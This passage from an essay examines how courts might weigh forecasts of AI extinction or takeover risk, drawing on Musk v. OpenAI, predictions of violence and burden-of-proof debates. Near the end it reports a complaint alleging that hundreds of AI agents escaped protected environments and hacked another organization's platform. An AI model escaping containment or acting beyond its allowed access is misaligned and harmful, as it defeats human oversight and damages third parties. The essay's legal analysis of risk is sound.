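More extreme claims of safety are even more vulnerable to flawed reasoning. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to court cases. Its example is a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the reasoning had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times the figure in the talk.

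Six superforecasters went further and gave AI extinction a chance of exactly zero, which the formula would also raise.

### A disclosure statement

In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said of the tournament that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that its numbers could be too high or too low. A witness who offers the 3% should be as frank. The statement might read:

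In October 2022, 29 AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. On 38 short-term questions, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters, whose median for this risk is 0.38%. Both groups expected too little progress in AI. In my judgment, the experts' reasoning has a 50% to 90% chance of being sound. My estimate of the risk is between 1.5% and 10%, depending on how high the risk is if their reasoning is unsound. It is unknown how often forecasts like this are wrong, or whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to this one.

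A real witness would have to choose the figures that rest on judgment and defend them under questioning. The opposing witness's statement would differ mainly in its numbers. That witness would cite 88 superforecasters instead of the 29 experts and give a final range of 0.2% to 8.7%.

### Common mistakes

The spread of the tournament's forecasts shows how much the participants disagreed, though people sometimes treat such a spread as an error rate. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, covers 163 answers about AI, seven of them exactly zero. It gives the other answers as yearly risks. When these are converted to total risks by 2100, the middle 90% range from about one in a million to 37%. If the participants had all copied one another, the spread would have been zero, but their forecasts would have been no more accurate.

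The spread between experts' forecasts does not cover all the doubt that forecasters admit to. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. A witness who gives the gap between the highest and lowest opinions as the "margin of error" has mistaken the spread of opinions for a measure of error.

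The Forecasting Research Institute published 95% confidence intervals for the median risk estimates of its more accurate and less accurate participants. It repeatedly drew random samples from its own participants, allowing repeats, and took the median each time. The intervals show how much each median depends on who took part, but they look scientific and can be mistaken for the forecast's error rate. Four times as many participants would make an interval about half as wide, even if they all shared the same false belief about AI. A lawyer can check for this confusion by asking whether the interval would shrink if the institute questioned more people.

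A witness can also choose a reference class after seeing the answer it gives. Freitas-Groff's weighted average for threatening inventions is 3.94%, which seems to confirm the experts' forecast. The geometric mean for species is 0.524%, which seems to confirm the superforecasters'. Critics call this "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to know which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is fair if the witness shows the whole list of classes. A witness who presents only one class and can't explain what was wrong with the others probably chose it for the answer it gives.

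Counting the same evidence twice is harder to spot. The sign is a source that appears both in the forecast's reasoning and in the argument for adjusting it. The witness would make this mistake by saying that Carlsmith's 5% independently supports the experts' 3%, because the tournament gave its participants a list of earlier estimates. According to one reader of Hadshar's post, four of the seven estimates were 5%. A participant thought many people had anchored on Carlsmith's number and on a 10% estimate by Toby Ord. The opposing lawyer would make the same mistake by arguing that the forecast should be lowered because AI predictions have a poor record. Several teams had already given that record as a reason for their low numbers.

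The last mistake is to support a forecast with a track record on a different kind of question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, the superforecasters will have the slightly better score, and someone may cite it in support of their 0.38% forecast of extinction. But an event that kills 50 people is very different from one that leaves fewer than 5,000 alive, and the superforecasters were more worried than the experts about the smaller harm. A witness who offers a track record should therefore disclose the questions as well as the score.

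## Deciding whether to admit, discount or exclude the forecast

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in California had to rule in March 2026 on extinction probabilities much like the experts' 3%. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, claimed that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission in order to make money. He wanted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, to tell the jury about its risks.

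### The Musk v. OpenAI rulings

OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell's testimony. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and described his views as speculative and alarmist. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Russell. The shared signature was awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the risk.

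Russell himself had doubts about the estimates. In a deposition in December 2025, a lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he replied that it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He couldn't say where the widely quoted figures came from, and described the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% as a best guess. But he thought people would accept a risk of only about one in 100 million per year, and he saw nothing in the experts' statements to suggest that the real risk was close to that low.

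At a hearing on March 13, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk at 1% to 3% a year for ten years, which adds up to between 10% and 26% over the decade. The lawyer objected that Russell had no scientific basis for the figure and that it might make jurors worry about themselves and their families, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. Musk's lawyers offered no figure and cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that the risk existed.

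In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, March 25, 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified and admitted three of his four opinions.

| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted | It bears directly on Musk's theory of the case |
| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Admitted | The same |
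| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Admitted | Russell's experience, and evidence of massive private investment |
| If the risks are not adequately addressed, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | It relied on other people's extinction probabilities, and the danger of unfair prejudice was too great |

Russell cited the probabilities to support his fourth opinion, but Musk's side confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own. Gonzalez Rogers held that an expert cannot simply pass other people's statements on to a jury. She also relied on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. She found that test met "to the extent" that the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities.

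The judge did not discuss a known or potential error rate for Russell's method. OpenAI had invoked *Daubert* and called the opinion unreliable, but she decided the matter on grounds of hearsay and prejudice. The ruling is therefore not authority for the view that a one-off forecast fails *Daubert*.

The fourth opinion also contained no number and said only that the risks "could" become catastrophic. The phrase "to the extent" left it unclear whether Russell could still mention catastrophe without the percentages. On April 30, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Russell could, and had prepared a slide that referred to the risk. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the judge barred Russell from discussing a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

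Molo protested that the jury should hear about scientifically accepted risks. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). But she mainly objected that the trial was about a charitable trust and that testimony about extinction would sidetrack it. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) quotes her as adding that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity. Her main objection would have applied equally to an extinction forecast with a very low error rate.

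Russell testified on May 4. Local News Matters reported that he warned of very high unemployment, the rapid spread of disinformation, and AI tools that would help "people with evil intent". He called AI safety an unsolved scientific problem and said the race to build AGI might make safety secondary. He also described a risk that a handful of companies would control most of the world's economic activity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that he was not there to assess OpenAI's safety policies.

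A few companies controlling most of the world's economy would be as unprecedented as an AI takeover, and nobody has an error rate for predicting it. The jury heard about this risk but was given no probability, so the claim was harder to check than a 3% forecast would have been.

### The damages estimate

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers admitted a different kind of one-off judgment. C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist hired by Musk's side, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. Nobody can rerun OpenAI's history without Musk to find the right percentage. No later event will reveal it either, so in that respect Wazzan's estimate is even harder to score than a forecast for 2100.

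The defendants called the method "made up" and its results unverifiable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). At the March hearing, the judge said the jury would understand that Wazzan was "pulling these numbers out of the air". When Musk's lawyer mentioned the range of 50% to 75%, she added "or 2%", as The Information's *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk* reported. Wazzan had calculated that Musk could be entitled to between $79 billion and $134 billion. If that amount were proportional to Musk's share, 2% would reduce it to less than $4 billion.

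Gonzalez Rogers let the jury hear Wazzan's estimate anyway, because admitting it did not depend on whether she agreed with him. He had based it on Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding, the stake Musk would have had under a 2017 proposal, Musk's stake in his own AI company, and Musk's nonfinancial contributions. His report explained why each factor mattered and how together they led to the range. He also had experience funding startups. When the defendants objected that he had used no accepted method, she replied that startups are unusual assets to value and that the facts of the case were fairly novel. She left the jury to decide whether he had picked convenient factors.

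Wazzan gave his own opinion, so the defendants' lawyers could ask him why he had said 50% rather than 2%. They could not usefully question Russell about how other people had arrived at probabilities he did not adopt. Wazzan also showed his reasoning, while Russell had said he did not know where the figures came from.

Other differences may have mattered too. If the jury had found for Musk, it would have needed some way to value his claim, but it did not need a probability of extinction to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. A damages estimate also doesn't frighten jurors, as a probability of extinction might. So it is hard to predict how Gonzalez Rogers would have treated the professor's defense of his own forecast. If he supported the 10% with six premises like Carlsmith's, his explanation would be at least as full as Wazzan's, and the forecast would be relevant in a case about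 the dangers of AI. His lawyer could fairly cite the ruling on Wazzan, though other judges would not have to follow it.

An explanation makes a number easier to criticize but doesn't make it accurate. The trial never tested Wazzan's number. On May 18, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ruwitch (2026) reported that she was holding a hearing on possible remedies when the verdict arrived.

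### Predictions that a person will be violent

Courts have much more experience with predictions that a particular person will be violent, which also concern a single case. Before a Texas defendant can receive a death sentence, jurors must decide whether he would probably commit further violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) concerned Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury had convicted of murdering a police officer. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would be dangerous. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

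The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' predictions of long-term violence were wrong two times in three. This figure covers only predictions that someone would be violent, so it resembles the share of a voice examiner's declared matches that are wrong. Such errors are usually hard to count because hospitals and prisons lock up the people psychiatrists call dangerous. Researchers could count them after court decisions forced hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania to release or transfer hundreds of such patients, most of whom did not become violent.

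The Court allowed the psychiatrists' testimony despite this error rate. The majority reasoned that psychiatrists were wrong most of the time but not always, and that cross-examination and opposing witnesses would help jurors decide whom to believe. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that jurors would give a doctor's word too much weight. Barefoot's lawyer had asked both psychiatrists about the unfavorable research. One disagreed with it, and the other, Grigson, said only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted it. The Association expelled Grigson in 1995, partly for claiming he could predict violence with certainty.

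*Barefoot* came ten years before *Daubert* and concerned what the Constitution allows, so courts can set stricter rules of evidence. In *Coble v. State* (2010), the highest criminal court in Texas held that a trial judge should have excluded a psychiatrist's prediction of violence. The psychiatrist had used his own method, cited no research to support it, and never checked whether his earlier predictions had come true. But the court thought the testimony had not affected the outcome and upheld the death sentence.

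A prediction that is wrong two times in three can still be informative. Suppose one in ten comparable prisoners becomes violent, but one in three of those whom a psychiatrist calls dangerous does. The psychiatrist's opinion then more than triples the estimated chance that a prisoner will become violent. Jurors who know that record should also treat Grigson's "one hundred percent" as about 33%. Nobody can correct the professor's 10% in this way, because there is no record of how often forecasts of AI takeover come true.

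### From a group to one person

Psychologists later developed methods of predicting violence that come with measured rates. Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey based the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide on the records of 618 men from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. The guide scores a man on 12 items, such as his age at the time of the offense, and places him in one of nine groups. Over about seven years, none of the 11 men in the lowest group committed another violent offense, while 55% of the 74 men in the seventh group and all nine men in the highest did.

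Even these rates are uncertain. If the true rate for the highest group were 75%, there would still be an 8% chance of all nine men reoffending. For the seventh group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 66%.

Suppose a defendant's score puts him in the seventh group. A psychologist who gives every man in that group a 55% chance of violence should be roughly calibrated, if these men are like the ones in Ontario. But nobody can tell from the score which of them will be violent, and a defendant may differ from the rest in ways the score doesn't measure. If he has since had a stroke that left him paralyzed, 55% is probably far too high. Applying the rate to prisoners in Texas also requires assuming that results from one Canadian hospital hold for them.

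Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued in 2007 that instruments for predicting reoffending are almost useless for individuals because the margin of error for one person is so wide. Other researchers replied that the three had confused uncertainty about whether a man will reoffend with uncertainty about his probability of reoffending. The outcome is uncertain even if 55% is exactly the right probability for him. The reply seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the group used to estimate that probability is the right one for him.

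A court assessing a forecast of AI takeover cannot reach that dispute, because it has no group comparable to the 74 men. Such a group would consist of civilizations that had built advanced AI, some of which had lost control of it. We know of only our own civilization, which is still developing the technology. Freitas-Groff counted inventions and species instead, but nobody has shown that they resemble AI as closely as prisoners with the same score resemble one another.

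Courts may soon be able to count events closer to the ones being forecast. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another organization's online platform. It also cites reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of other cyberattacks and similar incidents in which models acted without human intervention.

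If a witness could establish how many small losses of control occurred, and in how many uses of the models, a court would have a measured rate for them. That rate could support a forecast of more such incidents, which may be all the plaintiffs need to obtain a court order. Estimating the probability of a takeover from it would require a known relationship between the frequencies of small and very large incidents, like the one astronomers use for asteroids.

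### Three policies

A court could refuse to hear any forecast without a measured error rate. The best argument for doing so is that numbers can influence people more than the evidence behind them justifies, and people interpret the same number very differently. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk from AI at only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

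Extinction would also be so bad that the forecast can sway a juror who doubts the number. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. A juror who discounts a baseless 1% to 0.1% is still left with eight million expected deaths.

Strict exclusion is a problem because having a measured error rate is different from being reliable. A psychiatrist known to be wrong two times in three has a measured rate, while epidemiologists and damages experts often have none. The question a forecast was meant to answer also remains after the forecast is excluded. If a judge has to decide whether AI development is dangerous enough to restrict, somebody's estimate will affect the decision, even if nobody states it.

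A more permissive court could admit the forecast as long as the witness discloses its weaknesses, as in the statement drafted earlier for the 3% forecast. The opposing side could then attack the forecast, and listeners could decide how much to discount it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want forecasters outside court to explain their process and evidence so that officials can judge whether these are good enough. They praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency but reject its numbers as a basis for policy.

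But disclosure works much better when the witness has an error rate to disclose. Jurors who learn that a 3% forecast has an unknown error rate could halve the 3%, double it or leave it unchanged, and nobody could show that they were wrong. Grigson's answers also show how easily a confident witness can dismiss unfavorable research. Judges sitting without a jury and government agencies can handle the problem somewhat better by writing down how much weight they gave the forecast and why, so that others can criticize their reasoning.

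The court could instead look for flaws in the forecast and judge how likely they are to have produced a wrong answer. This doesn't require a measured error rate, and it is close to what Meixner and Seidman Diamond found judges doing. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants claimed lost profits of between about $200 million and more than $1 billion. Its expert reached those figures by comparing the company with the largest in its industry. The California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of this testimony because Sargon was too different from those companies for the comparison to make sense. A judge could examine the professor's choice of reference class in the same way, and ask which of the professor's assumptions would change the 10% estimate most if it were wrong.

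This policy could penalize experts for showing their reasoning. An opposing lawyer can attack each of Carlsmith's six premises but has almost nothing to attack when a witness says only "0.1%, in my experience." The judge should therefore count missing reasoning as a flaw, as *Joiner* allows. A harder problem is that judges may examine reasoning more critically when its conclusion seems strange or alarming. When Gonzalez Rogers spoke of risks she found credible, she may have been referring only to the opinions she had already admitted, but her remark shows how easily a ruling on methods can sound like a ruling on conclusions.

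If the danger from AI is the main issue in a case, it seems best to look for flaws in a forecast when deciding whether to admit it, and to require disclosure if the court admits it. Excluding the forecast makes more sense when the court can decide the case without it, as in *Musk v. OpenAI*, because jurors gain little from hearing it and may be frightened or distracted.

### Forecasts that AI is safe

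Suppose a company fighting a lawsuit that would restrict its work on AI calls the professor's colleague, who testifies that the chance of takeover is 0.1%. Neither expert's forecast has a known error rate, and decades without a takeover would barely help distinguish the colleague's 0.1% from the professor's 10%. A judge must therefore apply the same standard to both, whether that means excluding forecasts because nobody has measured the method's accuracy or asking the experts to explain each assumption.

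Under Gonzalez Rogers's order, if one side "opens the door" to a subject she excluded, the other can ask her to reconsider. If OpenAI's witnesses had assured the jury that AI posed no risk of catastrophe, Musk's lawyers could have asked her to let Russell answer them.

Excluding both forecasts treats the witnesses equally, but it puts the party with the burden of proof at a disadvantage, because that party loses when neither side has evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on advocates of restrictions. They think this is fair in public policy because a government should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would examine low estimates as closely as high ones only if people started using the low ones to justify restrictions.

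This is a reasonable view about who should lose when the evidence is too weak to decide, but it doesn't support the estimate of 0.1%. The company's lawyer doesn't need a forecast to argue that the other side has failed to prove its 10%. But if the lawyer claims that the true figure is 0.1%, the company has made its own forecast and has to defend it.

The burden of proof also doesn't always fall on those who want restrictions. Nuclear plant operators have to satisfy regulators that a plant is safe before running it, partly because an accident would harm people who never agreed to take the risk. Russell's standard of one in 100 million per year would put a similar burden on AI companies. A legislature could also use a low risk estimate to limit people's rights, for example by barring them from suing AI companies because it believed the technology was safe.

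If courts insisted on measured rates, the side with the burden of proof would lose every case about AI takeover, whatever the real danger. Those seeking restrictions could not establish a 10% risk by counting takeovers, nor could companies establish a risk below one in 100 million per year, since by the rule of three that would take about 300 million years without a takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Requiring companies to report incidents like those in the California complaint might pass both tests, so a government could adopt that policy without deciding between 0.38% and 3%. A ban on advanced AI would probably do more harm than good if the risk is negligible, as would letting companies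 build it without safeguards if the risk is high. Anyone who wants either policy has to rely on an estimate of the risk and explain why others should trust it.
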